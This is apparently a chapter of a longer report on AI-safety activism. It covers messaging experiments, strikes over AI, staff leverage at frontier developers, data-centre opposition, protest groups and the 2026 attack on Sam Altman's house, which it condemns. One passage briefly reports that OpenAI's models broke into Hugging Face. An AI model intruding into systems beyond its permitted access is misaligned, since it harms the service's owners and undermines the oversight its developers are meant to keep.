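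Some critics object that extinction warnings distract people from harm that AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that made this complaint. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three experiments on 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about extinction, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone.

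The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In one experiment, people who had read the headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was just short of statistical significance after correction. The drop did not recur when the researchers repeated the question with 4,800 new participants. All the groups still thought present harms were more likely than extinction.

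An ordinary reader can apparently worry about both. Institutions may find this harder, because a parliamentary committee can hold only a limited number of hearings and a foundation has limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises this reservation about the experiments, which tested individuals and so don't show where officials and funders direct their attention.

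### Recruiting on jobs and children, or on extinction

Campaigners who fear loss of control over AI can therefore either recruit through harms people already worry about or say plainly that AI might kill everyone.

A parent whose son has grown attached to a chatbot knows which company made it and can make a demand this year that might be met. She has a reason for anger and some hope of success, both of which van Zomeren and colleagues found to affect whether people act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that laws passed to help parents like her could also protect people from much larger dangers. To prevent suicides linked to chatbots, politicians might require companies to test models before release, admit outside auditors, pay for the damage they cause and not retaliate against whistleblowers. Regulators could later apply the same powers to a model that might escape human control. The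 paper compares this to how separate worries about dirty air, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy.

It also concedes the strategy's main danger: politicians might pass an age limit for chatbots and do nothing more. If a movement of office workers won a retraining fund and a year's notice of redundancies, most of its members would have what they joined for. Companies would go on training more capable models, and the organisers who wanted to prevent loss of control would have lost most of their supporters. The movement against nuclear testing lost supporters in a similar way after 1963, when testing moved underground and strontium levels in children's teeth fell.

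*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) gives some idea of what recruits might accept. In December 2025, the researchers showed 14,239 people in Brazil, Britain, China, Germany, India, South Africa and the United States pairs of hypothetical rules for AI. Each rule aimed at either safety or innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. These features varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each one influenced people's choices.

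People chose rules that aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than rules that aimed at innovation, a gap about four times as large as for the other features. In roughly 43 per cent of the pairs, both rules had the same aim. In the other pairs, people must have chosen the safety rule about 60 per cent of the time, a clear but not overwhelming lead. The rules also required no sacrifice from the respondents.

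The details are less encouraging for anyone who wants to use worries about jobs to win rules on loss of control. People had no clear preference between government rules and rules written by firms for AI in the workplace, though they preferred government rules for policing and war. Someone who joins a campaign over her job might therefore accept a promise from her employer. People in five countries preferred international rules, but Americans had no clear preference and the Chinese preferred national rules, and the agreement of those two countries would matter most.

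The first argument for plain speaking is honesty. If parents join a campaign for safer chatbots and later discover that its leaders mostly care about extinction, they may feel used, and the companies will readily tell them they were. Fewer people join because they fear loss of control, but a retraining fund won't satisfy those who do. The industry can answer everyday complaints one at a time, with parental controls or recycled water, but it has no easy answer to the charge that nobody knows how to control what it is building.

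Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that people treat extinction as embarrassing if campaigners mention it that way, and are readier to believe campaigners who describe it as a serious and obvious problem. ControlAI, a small campaign group, has taken the extinction argument to British politicians, and more than a hundred have publicly backed its campaign. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* adds, citing Hoes and Gilardi, that campaigners who make this argument needn't fear harming the other causes.

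Soares's evidence comes mostly from conversations, and a politician who agrees to a meeting is an unusually attentive listener. The message tests, by contrast, record reactions to a sentence or a short text from people who have mostly not heard the argument behind it. A skilled storyteller might do better than either a conversation or a short message. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes a study in which the most compelling of several stories about AI was an invented one about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. The others came from news reports. The lack of a particular person to picture may therefore put people off more than the size of a danger does.

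On present evidence, everyday harms are the better way to recruit large numbers, and the case for plain speaking is strongest with legislators and future campaign leaders. Whether a broad movement would help prevent loss of control depends on what it demands. Testing a model for harm to teenagers is quite different from testing whether it deceives its makers, but both tests are of little use unless a regulator can hold back a release. Parents can ask for that power, which an age limit doesn't provide. To test whether people recruited over everyday harms would settle too early, researchers could recruit one group with a message about jobs and another with a message about extinction, then offer both a retraining fund in exchange for dropping their other demands.

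### Radical tactics and moderate groups

After somebody attacked the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in 2026, moderate campaigners had reason to fear that the public would hold it against them too. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments relevant to that fear, with 2,772 participants in total. One was about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about two groups in the same movement. Some read that the first group held peaceful marches and teach-ins, and others read that it used radical tactics. In the animal rights version, the radical group's members blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over meat trucks and in some cases advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second, peaceful group.

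People supported the peaceful group more when the other group was radical. In the climate experiment, support for the peaceful group was 73 on a 100-point scale instead of 69, and willingness to attend its events or sign its petition was 53 instead of 49. These differences are small, between an eighth and a seventh of a standard deviation. Radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them, from an average of 3.9 to 3.0 in the animal rights experiment.

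Only the other group's tactics raised support for the peaceful group. Support did not rise when the other group merely wanted something more drastic, an end to all use of animals for food. Campaigners sometimes claim that demanding a total halt to AI makes milder proposals look reasonable. If everyone who makes the demand behaves politely, this experiment provides little evidence for that claim.

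Simpson and colleagues warn that their method may favour a positive result, because people who read about two groups within minutes of each other will naturally compare them. In politics, an opponent can spend months insisting that the two are the same. Markus Ostarek and colleagues found a similar effect outside the laboratory in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024). They surveyed people before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022, and those who became more aware of the group also became more favourable to Friends of the Earth. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* also reports that news of such protests helped the cause on balance, though reading a single article changed people's views very little.

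Blocking a motorway is disruptive, but it is very different from violence such as attacking someone's home. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow estimated that violent protests in American cities in 1968 moved enough white voters towards the Republicans to decide that year's presidential election, while nonviolent protests earlier in the decade had won support for civil rights. The experiments provide no evidence that AI campaigners would gain from violence.

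### From a click to a march

The petition in Social Change Lab's trial came at the end of a survey, when people had just been reading about AI and could sign in a minute or two. In its proposal, Social Change Lab had warned that messages that work in controlled settings may fail outside them. Running the experiment inside a real campaign can reduce this problem. Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Tell don't ask*, did so with the British branch of Extinction Rebellion, a climate group, using Facebook advertisements that reached more than 350,000 people. According to LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026), they compared an urgent instruction with a polite invitation to local events in Birmingham, Cardiff and Oxford. As their title indicates, they recommend the instruction. But responding to an advertisement takes far less commitment than attending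 meetings for years.

In *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), Davide Cantoni and colleagues studied whether people actually marched. They recruited students at a Hong Kong university before the annual pro-democracy march of 1 July 2016, and asked them whether they planned to go and how many of their fellow students they thought would. A day before the march, the researchers told a random selection of the students how many planned to go. Afterwards they asked all the students whether they had marched. Students became less likely to march if they learned that more of their fellow students planned to go than they had guessed, and more likely if they learned that fewer did.

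Olson's argument predicts this result, but the result seems to conflict with the finding that belief in a group's power makes people act. Both can be true, because believing that a group can win is different from believing that it needs one more person. A student who is sure that a large march will succeed may skip it for that reason.

Not everyone reacts this way. In *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements*, Anselm Hager and colleagues (2022) gave supporters of two German movements high or low estimates of how many people on their own side would turn out. The high estimate made supporters of the right-leaning movement less willing to protest and supporters of the left-leaning one more willing. The researchers think people on the left cared more about being with others. Telling people which of their friends are coming may therefore be safer for an AI campaign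 than announcing a record crowd.

Friends matter even more for keeping people involved. In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Leonardo Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2021) paid randomly chosen Hong Kong students to help estimate the size of the crowd at the 2017 march, which required them to attend. They also varied how many students in the same subject and year received the offer. In 2018, when no payment was offered, the students they had paid were more likely to march again, but only if enough of their classmates had also received the offer. By contrast, people usually sign online petitions alone, and most signers never meet.

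## Workers and AI company staff as a source of pressure

Colleagues see one another every day, unlike most people who sign an online petition, and some can stop work that their employer needs. Industrial workers used that power mainly to win better pay and hours, though West Virginia's miners also used it against black lung, a disease that develops slowly. Two groups have some of this power in the politics of AI. Workers whose jobs AI threatens often have unions with long bargaining experience. Few staff at frontier developers have a union, but their employers can't yet build a new model without them.

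### What strikers have won

In May 2023 about 11,500 American film and television writers went on strike. Their union had proposed limits on AI, and the studios had offered only a yearly meeting to discuss the technology. Actors joined them in July, and most scripted filming in the United States stopped. The writers stayed out for 148 days and the actors for 118.

The writers' contract lets a writer use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio can't require it and must say if material it hands over came from AI. The most valuable clause stops studios from using AI to lower writers' fees. A writer who revises someone else's script earns less than one who writes an original, so a studio could have had software produce a poor first draft and paid a person only to revise it. Under the contract, AI text doesn't count as an earlier writer's work. The two sides left open whether studios may train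 AI on old scripts.

Actors won the right to refuse a digital replica of themselves. If an actor on a film agrees to one, the studio has to pay for the days of work it replaces. Studios can still create a wholly artificial performer if they tell the union and give it a chance to bargain. About 22 per cent of the actors who voted rejected the deal, and its AI terms were among their main complaints.

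Video game performers struck for almost a year from July 2024. Their 2025 contract lets them suspend consent to the use of their digital replicas for new material during a strike. Without that right, a games company with hours of an actor's recorded voice might have kept producing new lines in that voice during a strike, whereas a mill owner lost a spinner's labor when the spinner walked out.

About 45,000 dockworkers on the American east and Gulf coasts won concessions after striking for only three days in October 2024. The contract they approved the following February raised wages by 62 per cent over six years, barred fully automated terminals and tied some new equipment to new jobs. Containers had eliminated most dock work decades earlier, but each remaining dockworker handles so much cargo that even a short strike is very expensive.

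Unions that relied on legislators have done less well. The Teamsters, who represent many truck drivers, twice got California's legislature to pass a bill requiring a human in heavy driverless trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2023 and 2024. In October 2025 he vetoed a union-backed bill that would have stopped employers from relying on software alone to discipline or dismiss workers. That month the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, published principles calling for workers to have a say in how employers introduce AI.

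Teachers' unions have bargained directly with an AI supplier. *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026) describes an agreement in which Microsoft promised the unions that it would not train AI on students' data and would tell teachers more about how its products work. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, presented the agreement as a substitute for laws that Congress had failed to pass. In 2025, her union had also accepted a share of $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to set up a training centre for teachers. The money gives the union a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, though Weingarten still called on politicians to treat safety as seriously as innovation.

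### Would unions strike over wider dangers?

Unions have mostly asked for things their own employers can grant, such as consent, notice and guaranteed jobs. An actor's right to refuse a digital replica doesn't stop someone from using a model to design a pathogen, and a film studio can't limit how OpenAI trains its models. American law also bars most unions from striking against one company to put pressure on another, so dockworkers who refused to unload computer chips until a developer improved its safety tests would probably be breaking the law. West Virginia's miners struck for a new law without legal protection, but their work had already made them ill.

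Construction workers have much more direct leverage over AI companies than actors or teachers do, because the companies need new data centres and can't build them without electricians and pipefitters. But these workers also gain from the construction. Understanding AI reports that in March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to ban data centre construction until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation. A screenwriter could support that ban without losing income, but it might deprive an electrician of several years of well-paid work. Building unions have generally supported data centre projects, much as Australia's steel unions defended the steel industry.

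Dockers with guaranteed jobs or office workers with a retraining fund could ignore the wider danger. Workers' efforts to protect their jobs do more for safety when they include demands for information or human control. For example, a nurse who wins the right to overrule a faulty diagnostic system protects her patients as well as her job. Pi and colleagues found that some professional and staff groups went further, contesting AI before it had harmed them in order to defend the ethics of their work.

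### What AI company staff can withhold

A few thousand people do most of the research and engineering behind the most capable models, and companies compete fiercely for them. *AI Talent Wars a Wildcard for Founders & Investors as Valuations Soar* (Renbarger and Weber, 2026) reports that in January 2026 even companies that build products on other firms' models were making eight-figure offers, and one was said to have hired an intern with a $20 million package. Renbarger and Weber couldn't tell whether such people were really worth so much or whether investors had lost their sense of proportion. Either way, a researcher with several job offers has less to lose by angering her manager.

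Demand for AI researchers weakens resignation as a form of protest, because a researcher who leaves one frontier developer over safety may end up doing similar work for another. If the safety staff walked out, the company could go on training models with fewer people checking them, but a walkout by the staff who run the training could slow it down.

Many employees also receive shares, which become theirs only after they have worked for a set period. Suppose a researcher holds $5 million in shares and a delay would cut their value by a fifth. She would lose $1 million even if she kept her job, far more than a striking spinner stood to lose. The shares therefore discourage her from protesting while she holds them, but once she has sold them, she may have enough money to protest without ever needing another job.

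In November 2023, staff at OpenAI, a frontier developer, overruled its board to bring back the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had dismissed him for not being "consistently candid", and Fortune (2024) reports that the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, led the push. *OpenAI uprising offers a critical lesson on maintaining employee confidence in leadership* (Abrams and Williams, 2023) describes hundreds of employees siding with Altman. More than 700 of about 770 threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. A sale that would have let employees cash in some of their shares was also at risk. Altman was back within five days, but the staff had not acted to make the company more cautious.

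### From Project Maven to "Pacing the Frontier"

The best-known staff protest over the use of AI was at Google in 2018. The company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage automatically under a contract called Project Maven. Several thousand employees signed a letter opposing the work, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

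Google did what the employees asked, but the Pentagon continued Project Maven with other contractors, and Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025. Pi and colleagues also cite staff protests against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google kept that contract and dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins in 2024. It probably responded differently in part because Maven was a small contract, while Nimbus was worth $1.2 billion to Google and Amazon together.

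In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter on the "right to warn". The Hill reports that six withheld their names. The signatories argued that staff were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking. They wanted the companies to drop agreements that banned criticism over risks, and South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* adds that they asked for protection from retaliation. OpenAI had already begun releasing former staff from such agreements after journalists exposed them. In 2025, California gave some staff of frontier developers legal protection, an idea the letter had helped put before legislators.

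Two years later, a much larger group signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter published on 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. It soon had 1,171 signatories from frontier companies. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research and that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, points out that the letter asked for the means to slow down later rather than a slowdown now, which let people with very different views sign.

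Some signatories of the statement had doubts. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). The signatories also included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the statement, while Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond (Gold 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording (Axios 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

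It is hard to call the statement a revolt, because an employer helped write it. The signatories asked nothing of their own companies and did not threaten to stop work. Their statement made it harder for politicians to dismiss fear of loss of control as a concern of outsiders, and it showed each signatory how many colleagues shared the worry. In Granovetter's terms, that could bring people with high thresholds closer to acting. But 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous in a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on the day of publication. Nearly a quarter, then, did not want to put their names even to a request that their employers would praise.

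### A resignation, three dismissals and a cancelled gift

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned publicly from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw his posts. Coxon left after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He was more credible because he gave up money and had nothing to gain from exaggerating what the company's models could do. He also said that he had never seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but that he worried about the pressure to do so later.

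Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Within days, Amodei and Altman both endorsed pacing the most advanced research. But Amodei had already signed the July statement, and Altman had said on the day it appeared that the industry might have to slow down, so Coxon can't have persuaded them of the principle. He probably made it more urgent for them to promise something definite.

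A resignation is the simplest way to withhold labour, but it can weaken pressure from inside the organisation. The economist Albert Hirschman described this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970): the people who care most about an organisation's faults tend to leave first, and those who remain are less likely to complain. Coxon seems to have understood this, because he urged researchers who stayed to "call for different conditions" (Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*). Some protesters also appeal to staff. In March 2026 about 200 people marched to Anthropic's headquarters in what Understanding AI calls the largest AI safety protest in American history. Its organiser, Michaël Trazzi, said he mainly wanted to reach employees who had joined because they expected the company to be responsible.

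Staff who stay and object risk dismissal. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Balesni had argued that companies should agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI said the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it had not punished them for speaking out. They denied sharing any secrets and said they never received a written explanation. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns, and a company can benefit from that fear even if it didn't intend to cause it. American labour law offers limited help, because it protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions much better than those who object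 to what their company makes.

OpenAI's staff had more success over a political gift. Greg Brockman, the company's president, and his wife gave $25 million to the super PAC Leading the Future in 2025, and the group said they would give the same amount in 2026. Employees saw the money as an attempt by their leaders to block regulation. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that on 1 June the company's strategy chief showed staff a blog post in which OpenAI declared that no outside political group spoke for it. Ten days after OpenAI published the post, Brockman told staff on the company's internal chat that he felt terrible about the distraction and had no plans to give more, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

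Brockman had already missed the super PAC's announced payment date, so he may have been having doubts before June. NDTV Profit links his decision to anger over a New York primary later that month, but his message came before the vote. Most likely, months of complaints from people he needed made the gift more trouble than it was worth. Leading the Future lost $25 million of the $140 million it had said was committed, and still had plenty to spend. In July some employees pledged more than $200,000 to a rival super PAC, less than a hundredth of what their complaints had probably led Brockman to withhold.

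Staff succeeded twice, over Maven and over the gift, and both times they had asked for something their employer could give up without losing much. No group of employees has yet made a frontier developer cancel a major training run.

### How automation could remove workers' leverage

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott, and without trying because firms need workers and customers and states need taxpayers. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI did the work, that money would go elsewhere and people would have less to withhold. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated or content.

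Competition is enough to make firms replace staff with AI, and a firm that does so then has more money to influence the rules on replacing staff. Kulveit and colleagues think people might keep a comfortable income for a while and still lose their say over how the economy develops. Unions would be among the first to notice this loss, since an employer that can replace workers with AI has less to fear from a strike.

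A hypothetical insurance office takes in $100,000 a day and pays its 100 claims handlers $40,000 a day in total, so a strike that stops all its income would cost it $60,000 a day. If software can settle three-quarters of the claims alone, a strike would stop only $25,000 of income and still save $40,000 in wages. The office would make $15,000 a day more during the strike than before it, and would have no reason to take most of the handlers back.

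The result changes if the software does three-quarters of the work on every claim and a person must finish each one. The office then needs only 25 handlers, whose wages come to $10,000, but if they strike, it loses all $100,000 of its income. They have more leverage than the original hundred had. Dockers likewise gained leverage after containers arrived. Automation can strengthen the remaining workers until it takes over the last step that needs a person.

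Another reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that states don't always neglect citizens whose work they can do without. Norway earns a great deal from oil and still treats its people well, while many other oil states do not. Norway was already a democracy with strong unions when it found the oil. That suggests people can keep their influence if they secure it in law before they lose their economic importance, though this has not been tested in a country that needs none of its people's labour.

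### How long the staff's leverage will last

AI research in 2026 still needs people, like the office where a person must finish each claim. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it adopted in May. In September, Anthropic said that Claude was leading 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind those figures. OpenAI said that its agents still needed human help on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results.

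The staff who choose research questions, judge results and decide when to start a large training run can still delay a frontier developer's work. Staff who mainly wrote code probably have less leverage than in 2023. If a company's staff walked out, it could keep selling its existing models and its AI agents could continue routine work, but it would struggle to produce a trustworthy new model.

That leverage will probably not last. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Companies often miss such dates, but Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose quickly in six months. Electricians and dockers may keep their leverage longer, because robots are further from being able to do their jobs, but they have less reason to use it against AI companies. AI company staff who want outside inspectors with the authority to stop a training run would do better to demand them while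 their employers still need people to build the next model.

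## Residents, parents, religious groups and campaigners, and their alliances

On 23 September 2025, hundreds of people came to a planning commission meeting in Howell Township, a community of 8,000 in southern Michigan. These meetings usually draw about three people, and the commission had to find a larger room. The crowd opposed a zoning exemption for a billion-dollar data centre, reportedly meant for Meta. Understanding AI reports that more than a hundred people spoke against it and that the meeting ran past two in the morning. The township later paused new data centres for six months, and in December the developer withdrew its application.

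AI researchers can delay a company because it needs their work. The people of Howell could stop one because it needed their township's permission.

### Residents who can refuse a site

Neighbours of a planned data centre come closer than almost anyone else in the politics of AI to meeting all four conditions. They share an interest in one piece of land, the developer has to apply by a certain date, and the hearing brings them together. They don't have to agree about anything else. Dan Bonello, who helped organise the Howell campaign, described goths with nose rings beside grandmothers with walkers. Chow and Booth report in *The People vs AI* that nearly 200 activists from both parties met in Virginia to voice their fears about AI and its data centres. These activists have used protests, lawsuits and election campaigns.

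When a township refuses a data centre, the company usually builds it elsewhere. If a company needs four sites and has ten to choose from, six townships can turn it away and it will still build all four. Refusals slow the industry only when they use up the spare sites or cause long delays, which may have begun to happen. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, estimated that $98 billion worth of projects were stalled or cancelled in the second quarter of 2025.

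Few of these residents set out to slow AI, though, and companies can address many of their complaints. Microsoft and other large operators have promised to keep their costs off other customers' electricity bills. In September 2026 the House of Representatives scheduled a vote on a bill with a similar aim. *Understanding AI* doubts that local activists will stay interested in AI once they have stopped construction next door.

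### Parents with a case against one company

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot made by Character.AI. She sued the company that October. A federal judge let most of the case go ahead in May 2025, and in September Garcia told a Senate subcommittee what had happened to her son. In January 2026 she and several other families agreed to settle with Character.AI and Google.

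Bereaved parents have leverage over a chatbot company because a lawsuit can make it hand over internal documents and face a jury, even though the parents are few and the company doesn't need their business. A settlement compensates the families, but it also lets the company avoid a trial and leaves the legal questions unresolved for the next family that sues.

Parents also have a standing with legislators that lobbyists lack. A senator can dismiss a forecast about 2030 more easily than a mother's account of something that has already happened. The risk is that legislators will offer parents a child-safety law in exchange for accepting a weak law on everything else. Garcia told Curi that parents would not take a good Kids Online Safety Act in return for a bad AI law, because "we don't trade lives". Her answer is evidence against the worry that parents would settle for an age limit and stop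 campaigning. But her loss is permanent, and parents who are only uneasy about a chatbot may be easier to satisfy.

### Churches, artists and scientists

Religious groups already have the organisation that a new movement lacks. They meet every week, own halls and raise money, so they are the kind of existing body that has an advantage under Olson's argument. In *Keep the Future Human*, Richardson describes a conference on AI where participants called religious communities essential partners because people trust them. They also noted that many of these communities felt unprepared to deal with AI.

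So far these groups have had little visible influence on the White House. In May 2025 two evangelical pastors, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to President Trump, whom most white evangelicals had voted for. They urged him to support useful AI tools but not autonomous machines smarter than people. Sixteen months later Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). He probably saw no risk of losing evangelical votes over AI.

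Artists and writers own work that AI companies want to use for training. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, for books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. But the judge had ruled three months earlier that training a model on lawfully bought books was legal, so the settlement did not give authors the right to refuse that use.

Scientists can withhold little except their approval. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training their most advanced systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to Dawn. No laboratory paused, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, soon founded his own AI company.

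Once events had frightened politicians, they listened to researchers more. Soon after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Nate Soares went to Washington to brief one member of Congress. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* reports that about six members came in and asked questions such as how much time they had. Soares had been giving the same warning for years, but AI had now risen from 29th to 22nd in Blue Rose Research's ranking of 39 issues.

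| Group | Harm it feels | Main demand | Leverage | Likely staying power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents near data centres | Higher bills, water use, a huge building next door | Build it somewhere else | Land and permits | Strong until the developer leaves |
| Bereaved parents | The death of a child | Safer chatbots, and companies that pay for harm | Lawsuits, standing with legislators | Strong, but they are few |
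| Religious groups | Threats to family, work and human dignity | AI that serves people | Members, trust, meeting places | Strong as organisations, though AI is one concern among many |
| Artists and writers | Lost income, unpaid use of their work | Consent and payment | Copyright | Strong while there is money to claim |
| Scientists | Fear of loss of control | A pause or binding limits | Credibility | Depends on events |
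| Safety campaigners | Fear of loss of control | A halt or binding rules | Publicity, access to politicians | Strong among a committed few, but often dependent on donors |

### PauseAI, ControlAI and the marches

PauseAI, founded in 2023, wants a pause in frontier AI development and has groups in 17 countries. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reports that PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the attack on Hugging Face and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. Bad news can evidently attract volunteers, though many may not stay.

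On 28 February 2026, PauseAI marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind with a new group, Pull the Plug, which wants citizens' assemblies with legal power to decide how AI develops. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* reports a peak crowd of about 300. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including a meeting afterwards where people discussed their fears in small groups. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had attracted a few dozen people. The marchers in February included three picture-book authors and illustrators, one of whom had sewn a flag describing AI as "the thief of everything", and several people who were mainly worried about data centres and water.

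The "Stop the AI Race" march in San Francisco on 21 March had a narrower aim. Its organisers asked each company to promise to pause if all the others did too. Understanding AI puts the turnout at 200, while Transformer estimates a few dozen to a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. Even on the highest counts, the two marches together drew about 700 people, compared with nearly a million who marched for the nuclear freeze in 1982.

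Michaël Trazzi, who led the San Francisco march, had first made the same demand through a hunger strike. In September 2025 he and Denys Sheremet sat outside Google DeepMind's London office for two and a half weeks. Four months later a journalist asked the company's head, Demis Hassabis, whether he would support a pause that every other company joined, and he replied "I think so". Trazzi counts that as a success, but the answer commits Hassabis to nothing as long as one rival refuses to pause.

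Campaigners disagree about whether to use direct action. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) follows Guido Reichstadter, who went without food for 30 days outside Anthropic's headquarters and got no reply from the company. He helped found Stop AI, a group separate from PauseAI, after he and another activist bonded over direct action, which PauseAI does not allow. Pull the Plug, a group with about 300 members, allows it. In autumn 2026, a few of its members interrupted a London dinner where an executive of the chip maker Nvidia was due to speak, and posted the video on Instagram.

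ControlAI lobbies politicians individually. A member of its staff briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025, and by the end of 2025 more than 100 had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. This support is weaker than the total suggests, because it includes members of the House of Lords and of the legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, who do not decide which bills the government introduces. Signing also carries little political risk unless somebody objects. But if the government writes a bill, ControlAI will already know a hundred politicians who have publicly committed themselves, which it could not get from a march of 300 people.

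Small groups can also help to pass laws. Sneha Revanur founded the group Encode at 15, and Qureshi, who interviewed her in 2026, links it to two landmark state laws. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed Encode's chief lawyer, and a sheriff's deputy delivered the papers while the lawyer was having dinner with his wife. The story brought Encode more attention than it had ever had.

### The attack on Sam Altman's house

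Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. He had written online about the risk that AI would cause human extinction. According to Transformer, officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack that listed the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Within two days police also arrested two people, reportedly unconnected to the first man, for shooting at the house, then released them while the investigation continued.

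The man had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". It is hard to judge the group's influence on him from fewer than two messages a month on a server that anyone can join. But an organisation that tells people AI may kill everyone has to expect that some of them will decide any means are justified. PauseAI's ban on even peaceful direct action makes its opposition to violence easier to show.

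People associated with Leading the Future, the AI industry's super PAC, blamed inflammatory language for the attacks, but some of that language may have come from their own side. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* reports that an investigation by journalist Taylor Lorenz and Tyler Johnston, who runs an industry watchdog, connected an account called "John Doomer" to Build American AI, the super PAC's sister organisation. Two weeks before the attack, the account had posted a picture of an assault rifle in response to a warning about AI.

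### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Residents, parents and churches each have something that safety campaigners lack, and the Future of Life Institute has tried to bring such groups together. In January 2026 it gathered about 90 political, religious and community leaders in New Orleans. Tina Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, reports that none of them knew who else was coming until they walked into the room. The institute invited nobody from the AI industry because one of its directors had seen companies dominate such meetings. At least 94 per cent of those present approved each position in the resulting declaration.

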